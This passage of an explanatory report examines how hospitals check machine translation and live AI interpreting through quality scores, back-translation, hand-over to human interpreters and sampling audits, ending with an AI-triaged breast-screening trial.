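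Google Translate put this into Chinese. When a person translated the Chinese literally back into English, the diagnosis became "seizure of seizure" and the last drug became "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians judged the error life-threatening.

| Aid | How it could catch the error | How it could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | A low score warns the physician | Most of the sentence is right, which pulls the score up |
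| Back-translation | The English comes back as "seizure of seizure" | A literal Chinese "bridge" comes back as "bridge" and matches the original |
| Error highlights | Colour marks the Chinese for the diagnosis and the drug | The physician cannot tell what the coloured words mean |
| Explanation | The model points out that "bridge" makes no sense to a Chinese reader | The model describes the wording as slightly awkward |
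| Questions and answers | "What is the diagnosis?" gets two different answers | "How long should the patient take clonazepam?" gets "one week" both times |

These entries are illustrative, except for the quality score, which did give this translation the lowest of three labels. None of the aids fixes the original wording, and "clonazepam bridge" is jargon even in English. If a physician had first rewritten it as "take clonazepam for one week while the other medicines start to work", the sentence would have been much easier to machine-translate.

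### What 65 physicians decided

Mehandru and colleagues tested quality scores and back-translation on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They took 28 sentences from six sets of discharge instructions, favouring complex sentences and words with several meanings, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine carried a moderate, high or life-threatening clinical risk.

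Each physician first judged all 28 translations without help, deciding whether they would give each one to a patient who read only Chinese and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 30 physicians to see a quality label for each sentence and 35 to see a back-translation, and asked everyone to judge the same translations again.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Each decision scores the physician's confidence divided by five, positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. The average score is multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A physician who is right 60% of the time, always with a confidence of 4, scores 16.

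| Group | Without help | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Quality labels | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Back-translation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The quality labels produced a statistically significant improvement, but the back-translations did not. With the aids, the quality-label group scored 11 points higher than the back-translation group, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. However, the quality-label group had already scored 3.3 points higher without help.

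The results were very different for the dangerous sentences. The table below gives the share of physicians who correctly withheld each of seven bad translations.

| Sentence about | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and clonazepam | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Starting two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
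| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| An opioid painkiller and driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The wording of the labels partly explains this. The underlying model, COMET-QE, scored each translation from −1 to 1, and the researchers converted the scores into three statements: that the translation was consistent with the source, that it kept most of the meaning, or that it kept only some and missed significant parts. Both high-risk translations got the middle label. Nearly half the physicians who saw that label beside the antibiotic instructions would have handed them over, although the missing meaning could have been the dose. Two of the nine harmful translations, both of moderate risk, got the top label.

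The cut-offs were also fragile. Mehandru and colleagues set them using one bilingual physician's judgements of 125 other sentences. The middle label covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101, and 10 of the 28 translations fell in that range, so a small change in score could have changed the advice.

Physicians who saw back-translations did better on inadequate translations but worse on adequate ones. Catching harmful errors doesn't by itself show good judgment, since a physician who refused every translation would catch them all. Back-translation probably exposed real mistakes and also made physicians warier of clumsy English introduced by translating the text back. That wariness is useful when it prevents a wrong dose, but each needless refusal leaves a patient waiting for a translator or going home with English instructions.

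After the experiment, physicians rated their confidence in using the quality scores at work at 2.6 out of 5 and their confidence in Google Translate at 1.6, even though the Google Translate arrangement had caught more of the dangerous errors. They most wanted a plain indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant error categories.

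A hospital could use the same labels to decide which sentences a translator should review. If it sent every sentence without the top label, the translator would see 14 of the 28, including 7 of the 9 harmful ones, for a sensitivity of 78% and a positive predictive value of 50%. With only nine harmful sentences, however, the true sensitivity could be from about 40% to 97%.

The positive predictive value would also fall in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult sentences. They cite a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues in which 8% of machine-translated sentences in Chinese and 2% in Spanish carried a risk of clinically significant harm. If the trigger flagged harmful and harmless sentences at the same rates as in the experiment, about 16% of its flags would be correct in Chinese and 4% in Spanish. A translator would have to check about 24 flagged Spanish sentences to find one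 harmful error.

### Four aids side by side

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared error highlights, explanations, back-translation and question-and-answer tables. They recruited 73 people in the US who spoke English and little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. Participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance and deciding whether a Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it.

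Each participant judged 20 translations, first without help and then with one randomly assigned aid, with 18 people in each group. Most of the translations contained errors deliberately added using a language model. Five bilingual annotators had judged by majority that ten translations were safe to share, including five with only trivial errors, and that the other ten needed review.

| Aid | Right decisions without help | Right decisions with the aid | Bad translations caught with the aid | Good translations accepted with the aid |
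|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 80.5% |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 84.8% |

Without help, participants across all groups caught 50.9% of the bad translations, about what coin-flipping would achieve. Back-translation raised the share of right decisions by 11.3 percentage points, the question-and-answer tables raised it by 10.6, and explanations raised it by 5.9. These gains were statistically significant, but the 5.4-point gain from highlights was not.

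The half-point difference between explanations and highlights is weak evidence against highlights. Better evidence is that people who used highlights were significantly less accurate than people who used the question-and-answer tables. Highlight users also reported the highest mental burden, 4.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4 for every other aid.

Highlights failed mainly because they marked words in Spanish. One participant called them useless because nothing showed what the highlighted words meant, and another could not judge whether the error detection was right. The highlights may also have marked the wrong words. Lavie and colleagues report that automated systems still struggle to pinpoint errors and grade their severity. A translator could read the Spanish, so this experiment is no reason to leave highlights out of a translator's software.

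The ranking of the other aids depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Explanations helped people catch about as many bad translations as the question-and-answer tables did, but they also led people to reject good ones. Participants shown an explanation switched from rightly sharing a translation to wrongly holding it back in 31 decisions, compared with 10 for back-translation. Overall accuracy counts that switch as just as bad as sharing a dangerous translation. A hospital would consider sharing the dangerous translation worse, so it might rate explanations more highly than Ki and colleagues do.

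The question-and-answer tables did not differ significantly from back-translation in final accuracy, and the people who got them were already somewhat better at the task before they saw any aid. Since the tables draw half their answers from a back-translation, they can also miss the same errors it does. A clinic that already has a translation system can get much of the benefit by using it to translate the output back into the original language.

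Back-translation improved overall decisions here but not among Mehandru's physicians. The artificial errors used here may explain the difference. A word changed or left out of an otherwise correct Spanish sentence tends to show up clearly in English, but real machine output can be awkward throughout, which makes a harmful error harder to spot among harmless oddities. Even with the best aid, people would still have shared 31% of the bad translations.

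### Eight radiologists and 30 shared reports

A hospital could let software, rather than people who cannot read the translation, choose what a bilingual expert reviews. Seibold and colleagues tested this at University Hospital Heidelberg with 310 German radiology reports that DeepL had translated into English. Eight radiologists, who worked in German and described their English as professional, compared the reports with their translations, rated each translation from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent), and corrected what they thought was wrong. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each of the other 280 went to just one radiologist.

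They rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. Some errors were serious. For example, "Mehrsklerosierung", which refers to increased hardening (sclerosis) of tissue, was translated as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

The researchers then tested whether automated methods could identify the reports that needed review, defined as those that at least one of the eight readers had rated 2 or lower. Eighteen of the 30 reports met this definition. The methods included quality estimation and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, which graded each translation against the German. No method did reliably better than guessing, as shown by the AUCs of 0.51 to 0.65 mentioned earlier.

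This is weaker evidence against automated triggers than it seems, because the radiologists hardly agreed on the ratings. Their agreement was 0.078 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If poor ratings fell entirely at random, at the study's overall rate of 11%, about 61% of reports, or 18 of the 30, would get a poor rating from at least one of eight readers, and 18 did. The methods therefore largely had to predict which reports happened to get a harsh reader.

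When the researchers required two poor ratings instead of one, 8 of the 30 reports needed review, and the two language models reached AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from about 0.6 to 0.95, but the result is more encouraging, and this definition depends less on how harshly any one reader rates.

The test was also small. With 18 reports in one group and 12 in the other, a method needs an AUC of about 0.71 to be distinguishable from guessing, so a moderately useful trigger could easily have failed.

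Seibold and colleagues report that readers agreed much more on their corrections than on their ratings. A plausible reason is that a rating combines several private judgements. Two radiologists can both notice that a translation names the wrong joint, but one gives it a 2 because the error could mislead a surgeon, while the other gives it a 4 because everything else is right. To make the same correction, they only need to agree that the joint is wrong.

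However, the figure behind that claim is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers compared the corrected reports using BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share, and got an average of 83 out of 100. But every reader started from the same DeepL draft, so text that nobody changed counts as agreement. If two readers each changed five scattered words in a 136-word report, the median length, and never changed the same word, their versions would still score about 81.

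Better evidence comes from a model that the team trained to predict corrections. They split the reports into overlapping passages of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the model on corrections to the 280 single-reader reports. They also trained it on artificial errors, such as swapped left and right, changed numbers and altered negatives. On the 30 shared reports, the model predicted which passages at least six of the eight readers had edited with an AUC of 0.731. No model could have predicted random edits this well, so the readers must have agreed to some degree on what was wrong.

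An AUC of 0.731 is useful but not high. If the scores for sound and faulty passages are normally distributed, the hospital would have to flag about half the sound passages to catch 80% of the faulty ones, and nearly four-fifths of them to catch 95%. The quoted uncertainty range of 0.688 to 0.769 is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated overlapping passages from the same report as independent. The model also predicts edits, many of which have nothing to do with safety.

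More careful labels would help anyone training or testing such a trigger. For the medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026), one bilingual expert scored and corrected each translation, then another scored it independently, checked the revision and fixed any remaining errors. This produces a single agreed text, but the second expert sees the first one's changes and may defer to them.

### What a review trigger can be trusted to do

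Translators can use today's triggers to decide which texts to review first. If they will eventually read everything, a poor score on a harmless text only moves it to the front of the queue, and a good score on a harmful text delays its review but does not release it unread. This use also fits the US review requirement, which still applies when a text scores well.

A trigger can also catch some gross failures, though people often do better. Lavie and colleagues examined translations that human judges had scored below 10 out of 100, many of them in the wrong language, dialect or script. They scored detection on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with 100% being perfect. For Serbian, a second human judge reached 86% and the best automated system 74%. For Icelandic, where the wrong language was not the main problem, the human reached 46% and the best system 54%.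 A hospital could cheaply add a separate check that the output is in the right language and script.

Releasing every sentence the trigger does not flag is much riskier. Based on the rates from the physician experiment and Khoong's 8% for Chinese, about 3% of unflagged sentences would still be harmful, so a sheet of ten unflagged sentences would have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one harmful error. Newer translation systems and scoring models should improve on this, but a hospital would need to measure by how much.

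The scorer should also be separate from the translator. Lavie and colleagues warn against judging a translation system with a score used in any part of its training, because the system may have learned to raise that score without translating better. Using the same system for translation and back-translation is similarly risky, since it may mistranslate a term consistently in both directions.

The translation evaluation campaign at EMNLP (2026), a language-processing conference, added a task in which systems must detect sentences that contain no errors. Systems that do well on this task may still be unreliable in languages with little training text, where automated scores agree poorly with human judgement. These are often the languages with the fewest translators. A hospital that wanted to release sentences unread when a system marks them error-free would have to test those sentences in each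 language separately. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, its translators would have to read about 300 of them, chosen at random, and find none harmful.

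## Live AI interpreting with a human interpreter on call

There is no time to review a live translation, because the patient hears it within seconds and answers it or acts on it. AI interpreting therefore depends on handing the conversation to a human interpreter when it goes wrong and auditing recordings afterwards.

### Five steps between two voices

A typical system is LingualAI, an app built at UTHealth Houston, a university health centre in Texas, and described by Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*. Suppose a doctor says "take fifteen milligrams at night" to a patient who speaks Spanish:

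1. The app records the doctor's voice.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into English text. It might write "fifty" instead of "fifteen".
3. Another step refines the text using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary. It might correct the dose, or leave it alone because fifty is also plausible.
4. Translation software turns the text into Spanish.
5. A synthetic voice reads the Spanish aloud.

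Each step works on the output of the previous step. If each step handled 98% of messages correctly and faults occurred independently, about 10% of messages would contain a fault.

This chain also weakens the automated checks used for written translation, because the source text they rely on is now the machine's own transcript. If the transcript has "fifty" where the doctor said another number, the Spanish for "fifty" is still a correct translation of the transcript, and a back-translation will match. LingualAI shows the transcript on screen, so the doctor could notice the wrong number, but only by reading the screen instead of watching the patient. If the error occurs in the fourth step, the transcript of the doctor's words looks right, and only somebody who knows both languages can catch the error.

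Singh and colleagues measured an average delay of 9.7 seconds per message, which they consider short enough for smooth conversation. Each of their scripted visits had 11 lines, so the delays would add up to nearly two minutes. Requiring an interpreter to approve every message before the patient heard it would make the delays longer, and an interpreter who has to listen to the whole visit could interpret it directly instead.

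Singh and colleagues propose that interpreters supervise AI conversations and step in when needed. Opalite, one of the vendors Haynes describes, already lets staff watch and correct translations as they happen. But an interpreter who supervises a single conversation saves no interpreter time, and one who supervises four can listen closely to only one at a time. The software would then have to indicate which conversation needs attention, and these alerts would be review triggers with the same weaknesses as the ones used for written text.

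### Who can ask for a human

| Who starts the hand-over | What might prompt it | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Garbled speech, an unfamiliar dialect, or a wish to speak through a person | A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning |
| Clinician | An answer that does not fit the question, or a turn to a serious subject | A wrong answer that happens to fit |
| System | A low confidence score, an ambiguous term, or a topic listed as high-risk | An error made with high confidence |

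Patients and clinicians can react to a translation mistake only if it sounds wrong. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) recorded a mistranslation that turned the instruction "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "If you don't have a headache every morning". The patient hears a normal sentence about headaches, and the doctor has no reason to think anything went wrong.

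Some patients who do notice a problem will not mention it. *Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that patients with limited English proficiency may censor themselves because of stigma, fear of judgement or mistrust of institutions. A patient who is reluctant to contradict a doctor may be just as reluctant to reject the doctor's interpreter, especially if the doctor is holding the device with the button for requesting a human.

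Clinicians may also be too optimistic. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on voice translation in live consultations in which health professionals said they achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. A clinician who has an answer to every question on the form may see no reason to call an interpreter.

A system that starts the hand-over itself would not depend on anyone noticing or speaking up. Singh and colleagues propose triggers for high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, low confidence and ambiguous terms, but they did not test whether LingualAI's triggers fire at the right moments. Opalite automatically flags medium- and high-risk content for human review, according to Haynes. On most platforms, however, the patient or clinician must start the switch by hand, according to *Human Escalation*, a page by Heldenberg,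 the chief executive of the vendor No Barrier.

### Starting again from zero

When someone asks for a human interpreter on one of these platforms, the AI session ends. Heldenberg reports that the interpreter starts with no history of the conversation and that the patient may have to repeat clinical information.

The repetition is tedious, but a more serious problem is that the hand-over protects only the rest of the conversation. Earlier errors remain if nobody repeats what the AI mistranslated. Suppose a patient says that penicillin makes her throat swell, and the AI interpreter tells the doctor that she has had a sore throat. Ten minutes later, they begin discussing a worrying scan and the doctor calls a human interpreter. The interpreter knows nothing about the penicillin, and the doctor still believes the patient has no allergies.

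Giving the interpreter the AI's transcript would save time but also pass on the AI's mistakes, and an interpreter who starts from a confidently worded English summary may accept it. It is safer for the doctor to ask the most important questions again through the interpreter: allergies, current medicines, pregnancy, and anything the patient has agreed to. This takes a few minutes, and a busy doctor might delay switching to the interpreter partly for this reason.

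The human interpreter may also be slow to arrive. Haynes notes that the new AI vendors do not run large networks of human interpreters, so a hospital may have to get one from a second company. Even established vendors count a language as covered if they have any interpreter for it, although patients who speak rare languages may wait a long time. So hand-over is likely to be slowest in the languages AI handles worst.

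An interpreting error can also enter the medical record and persist after the visit. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three medical students acted out five consultations in English and Spanish. The student playing the interpreter made 20 scripted errors, and two commercial AI scribes drafted notes from the recordings.

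One scribe carried 11 of the 20 interpreting errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Errors in interpreting the patient reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician (3 and 2 out of 10). In one scene the clinician asked about black stools or bright-red blood, the interpreter mentioned only the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes' notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding.

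The scribes sometimes did better than the interpreter. One of them noted a child's wheezing, mentioned in the original Spanish, after the interpreter had left it out. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 scripted errors. The interpreter was human, and an AI interpreter that also writes the notes could do worse if it works only from its own translation, with no second version of the conversation to draw on.

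### Why two studies of AI interpreting disagree

In the LingualAI evaluation, the system matched certified interpreters on some measures, while Feinberg and colleagues found that Google Translate made about seven times as many clinically significant errors as human interpreters. The studies used such different methods that both results could be right.

Singh and colleagues scripted three ear, nose and throat consultations with 33 lines in total. Native speakers recorded the lines, and LingualAI and two certified interpreters translated them between English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the audio from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. They were not told which voice was LingualAI's, though some may have guessed from the synthetic speech.

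The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 0.30 points. LingualAI would pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was below that margin.

| Quality | Interpreters | LingualAI | Upper limit of the difference | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.18 | Yes |
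| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | 0.72 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.49 | No |
| Confidence in clinical use | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.84 | No |

LingualAI passed on 3 of the 12 qualities. With a stricter margin of 0.20, applied to two of the three consultations, only terminology passed. Calling the system "non-inferior to interpreters" without naming the qualities is therefore misleading, although meaning and terminology are probably the most important for safety.

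Rare, serious errors might not show up in these averages, as with the ratings of post-edited discharge instructions. If LingualAI had matched the interpreters on 97 of every 100 lines and got the other three completely wrong, its average for meaning would have fallen by about 0.11, close to the difference the raters found. Nothing suggests that this happened. The raters also agreed only modestly (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and several people who ran the study work at the institution that built the app.

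Feinberg and colleagues at Georgia State University counted errors in machine and human interpreting. They took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits, averaging 78.5 words and including "um" and "ah". An investigator read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Human interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators then translated both versions back into English, two researchers looked for discrepancies, and a clinician judged which ones mattered clinically.

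| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreters: same |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 (14%) | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 (14%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 (29%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 (36%) | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 (50%) | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 (57%) | 0 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The choice of languages explains much of the contrast between the studies. Singh and colleagues tested only Spanish, one of the two languages on which Google did best. Length also matters, because a long passage has more chances to contain an error than a single line of dialogue. If errors were independent, a 2% chance of an error in each ten-word sentence would produce an error in about 14% of these passages, which is Google's Spanish rate. The LingualAI ratings are compatible with a similar error rate per sentence, so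 the two studies may not disagree about Spanish.

The speech also differed. The LingualAI scripts contained simple, clear questions such as "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?", while the Georgia State passages rambled and doubled back, as real doctors do when they talk. LingualAI also has a step that refines the transcript with medical vocabulary, whereas Google Translate is a general-purpose tool.

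The Georgia State method could have overstated or understated how well Google would perform in a clinic. The investigator read into a phone without the background noise and overlapping voices of a real consultation. But some passages ran to 140 words, and a sensible doctor would stop after each sentence. The test also covered only what doctors say, and a patient describing pain in their own words may be harder to translate.

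With only 14 passages per language, Google's true error rate on such passages could be anywhere from about 2% to 43% in Spanish and from 29% to 82% in Burmese. The human results depend heavily on individual interpreters, since the Amharic interpreter made three of the four clinically significant errors. None of the interpreters held national certification, although all had completed a recognised training course.

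The Burmese counts also seem inconsistent. The table lists eight passages as clinically wrong but only four as linguistically wrong, even though the clinician reviewed only passages in which the researchers had found a discrepancy. The linguistic column may leave out some partial errors. The overall gap between 28 errors and 4 is too large for this to explain, but the figures for single languages are less reliable.

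Other evidence also suggests that results vary by language. *AI-TransLATE* (2025) tested a speech tool developed with Mayo Clinic funding on scripted intensive-care conversations. The tool did consistently well in Spanish and Turkish, but its results in Chinese and Arabic varied because of omissions and wrong terms. Scores for all four languages still reached the "acceptable" level of 16 out of 20. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of three commercial apps that found none of them suitable for safe two-way clinical conversation.

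### Sorting conversations before they begin

Because people often fail to notice when a conversation needs a human, a hospital can decide in advance which conversations AI may interpret. Haynes sets out a hypothetical framework with three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Human interpreter required | Consent to surgery, end-of-life discussions, mental health visits, a new cancer diagnosis, emergency care for stroke or sepsis |
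| AI with human review or a human on call | Preparing for a colonoscopy, routine primary care follow-up |
| AI alone | Booking appointments, directions to radiology |

The top tier broadly matches current US policy. Haynes reports that the federal health department does not accept AI as a substitute for a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related contexts.

The middle tier is the hardest to manage. In one example, a clinician at a follow-up visit asks "Any new issues?", and the patient might reply that they have a rash or that they have been thinking about suicide. The second answer would move the conversation into the top tier, but the clinician will know this only if the AI translates it correctly. A rule based on the topic therefore needs a quick hand-over to a human interpreter.

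The tiers also don't account for language. According to the Georgia State figures, a routine follow-up in Burmese could be riskier than a more serious conversation in Spanish. A hospital could move every clinical conversation up a tier in languages where it has not tested the system.

Cost is a weaker argument for AI than it appears. Singh and colleagues estimate that ten minutes of LingualAI costs 3 to 4 cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a telephone or video interpreter. In the Georgia State study, interpreters made 86% fewer clinically significant errors than Google (4 versus 28). With that reduction, if a harmful error costs $1,000 on average, paying $10.60 for an interpreter is worthwhile when the chance of such an error exceeds about 1.2%. Google made a clinically significant error in 14% of Spanish passages, so the interpreter would be worth the money even if only one in ten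 of those caused harm.

That calculation assumes an interpreter is available immediately. St James's Hospital in Dublin is looking for a tool because interpreters sometimes are not. According to *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026), the hospital wants the tool for urgent situations and for short appointments with quick questions about medical history.

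Haynes's framework would reserve some urgent situations for human interpreters. A patient with a suspected stroke, for example, needs the most reliable interpreting but can't wait half an hour for it. It is sensible to request a human interpreter as soon as the patient arrives and use AI until the interpreter joins. The hand-over then happens by default, without anyone having to notice an error first.

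### What hospitals have reported

Several health systems already use live AI interpreting. In 2024, a Northern Ireland health trust introduced a pocket-sized device that translates up to 108 languages, and Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) lists two emergency departments among the places using it. Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024) reports that the pilot had reached at least 20 GP practices by October 2024 and was due to run until March 2025.

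In London, The Hillingdon Hospitals' *Additional translation tool supports better patient care* describes a product with live machine translation and tells patients they can still book an interpreter. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* that Monash Health, in Australia, began a trial of AI translation across its hospitals and clinics in 2026, initially in ten languages.

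In a December Irish Times column, *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) calls AI translation a good news story and argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Emergency departments are demanding because they are noisy and hurried, but many exchanges there are short and factual. A tool that correctly translates "Where does it hurt?" may still fail in a long conversation about whether to start chemotherapy. Neither St James's nor Ireland's Health Service Executive appears to have published results from emergency-department use.

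Hospitals do not seem to have published basic data on hand-over elsewhere, such as how often AI sessions end with a human interpreter, who asks for one, how long the human takes to join, or how often the human discovers an earlier mistake. No one has measured how many sessions should have gone to a human but did not, or whether patients come to more or less harm than with the interpreting they would otherwise have had.

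The first few of these would be easy to record. The software could log the language, who requested the switch, and the times of the request and of the interpreter's first words. The interpreter could note any earlier error that came to light. Haynes recommends that contracts with California's Medicaid plans require reporting on AI use, including volume, languages and incidents. Hand-overs would fit well in those reports.

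Like an override rate, a hand-over rate is ambiguous on its own. If 2% of Spanish sessions and 2% of Burmese sessions end with a human, the AI may be equally good in both languages, but it is more likely that Burmese speakers have given up asking for a human because nobody is available. Finding out which is true requires an audit of the sessions that stayed with the AI.

### What 300 clean sessions show

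In an audit, a qualified interpreter listens to recorded sessions to find harmful errors. The recordings must include the original speech because the AI's transcript may contain the same errors. The medical notes may contain them too, as the scribe experiment showed.

The 300-sample rule for translated sentences also applies to sessions. If 300 random sessions contain no harmful error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of sessions with one is below about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harmful error in 300 sessions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. For other sample sizes with no harmful errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions.

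Even a system that makes harmful errors in only 0.5% of sessions, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of showing at least one in 300 sessions. If auditors find exactly one, the hospital needs about 470 sessions in total to support the same 1% claim. That claim also assumes that auditors catch every harmful error. If they catch only 70%, 300 sessions with no detected errors support only an upper limit of about 1.4%.

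The larger difficulty is getting enough sessions in each language. St James's hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025. The table below is calculated as if AI had handled all of those conversations, which the hospital is not proposing. The last row is for a hypothetical rarer language.

| Language | Sessions a year | Time to collect 300 | Share of a pooled sample of 300 | Highest error rate compatible with a clean share |
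|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 1,852 | 2 months | 59 | 5% |
| Portuguese | 1,033 | 3.5 months | 33 | 9% |
| Polish | 690 | 5 months | 22 | 13% |
| Rarer language | 240 | 15 months | 8 | 31% |

If the hospital samples 300 sessions across all languages and finds no errors, it can claim an overall error rate below 1%. But the rarer language, with 20 sessions a month, contributes only about eight sessions to that sample. Even if those eight contain no errors, harmful errors could still occur in nearly a third of that language's conversations.

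Even if every session in the rarer language were audited, reaching 300 would take 15 months, and many languages are rarer still. BreakingNews.ie's *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times* reports that Tallaght University Hospital made 10,793 bookings in 64 languages over 17 months, about 29% of them for Ukrainian. The other 63 languages averaged about seven bookings a month each. At that rate, reaching 300 sessions in one language would take more than three and a half years.

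Pooling error rates across languages can hide a failure in one of them, even when every session is audited. A clinic might have 980 sessions in Spanish, 0.2% of which contain a harmful error, and 20 in Burmese, 30% of which do. That makes about two errors in Spanish and six in Burmese, or 0.8% overall, so the clinic would meet a 1% target despite the high error rate in Burmese. If the Spanish rate then improved, the overall rate would fall further, but Burmese-speaking patients would be no better off.

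A hospital should therefore report error rates by language, with the number of sessions beside each rate. For the rarest languages, it may have to report that the error rate is unknown and keep using human interpreters for anything clinical. It can also audit a larger share of sessions in those languages, although this takes time from the few interpreters needed on the wards.

### When the supplier changes the model

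All these calculations assume that the system stays the same while the hospital collects its sample. Rabotin and colleagues warn that frequent, unannounced updates to AI models limit the reproducibility of results. Feinberg and colleagues could describe the version of Google Translate they tested only as the latest one available in early 2026.

Suppose the supplier replaces the translation model ten months into the 15-month audit. The hospital still collects 300 clean sessions, but 200 are from the old model. The 100 from the new model show only that its error rate is below about 3%. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the hospital gets at most 60 sessions from each version in that language. Even if all 60 are clean, they show only that the error rate is below about 5%.

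Without a version number, the hospital would not know that an update had made its evidence out of date. The speech recogniser, the translation model and the synthetic voice may also come from different companies and change on different dates. Statistical drift detection can sometimes reveal a change from the results alone, but it works poorly with 20 sessions a month.

A more practical approach is to play a fixed set of recordings in each language through the system every week. If the output changes, the system has probably changed. Some systems translate the same recording slightly differently each time, so the hospital should first play each recording several times to learn what variation is normal. Interpreters then need to grade only the translations that differ in meaning from ones they have already approved.

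The recordings should come from real consultations, with patients' consent, because tidy scripts can make a system look better than it is. Some patients will refuse, and the patient navigators Huang and colleagues interviewed raised privacy concerns. With enough recordings, a hospital could test a new model in a rare language within days instead of waiting 15 months for live sessions.

The hospital's contract could also require the supplier to label every session with the version of each component, give notice of changes, and keep the old version running until the hospital has tested the new one. If the new model fails in one language, the hospital can then switch only that language back to human interpreters. Even if the model passes, the count of live sessions has to start again from zero, because the test recordings cover only the accents, noises and subjects that the hospital thought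 to include.

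## Breast screening: AI that decides how many people look

Breast screening programmes eventually find out about most of the cancers they missed, whereas hospitals that use AI interpreting seldom find out which conversations went wrong. The missed cancers are diagnosed when symptoms appear or at a later screening, so researchers can measure how well software and people share the work of reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening.

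European programmes normally use double reading. In Germany, two radiologists independently look at four images of each woman's breasts. If either sees something suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist discuss the case at a consensus conference. If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. Roughly six women in every 1,000 screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers.

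### One reading or two

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. In 2021 and 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, Transpara software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

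| Score | Share of scans | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 92% | One radiologist |
| 10 | 7.2% | Two radiologists |
| Very top of 10 (included in the row above) | 1.2% | Two radiologists, told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |
| No score | 0.7% | Two radiologists, without AI |

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to switch these marks on only after examining the images themselves. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early because they hoped readers would recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low and look harder when they knew it was high. But when the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan, and that radiologist has already seen the reassuring score.

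| Result | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The true increase in detection could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

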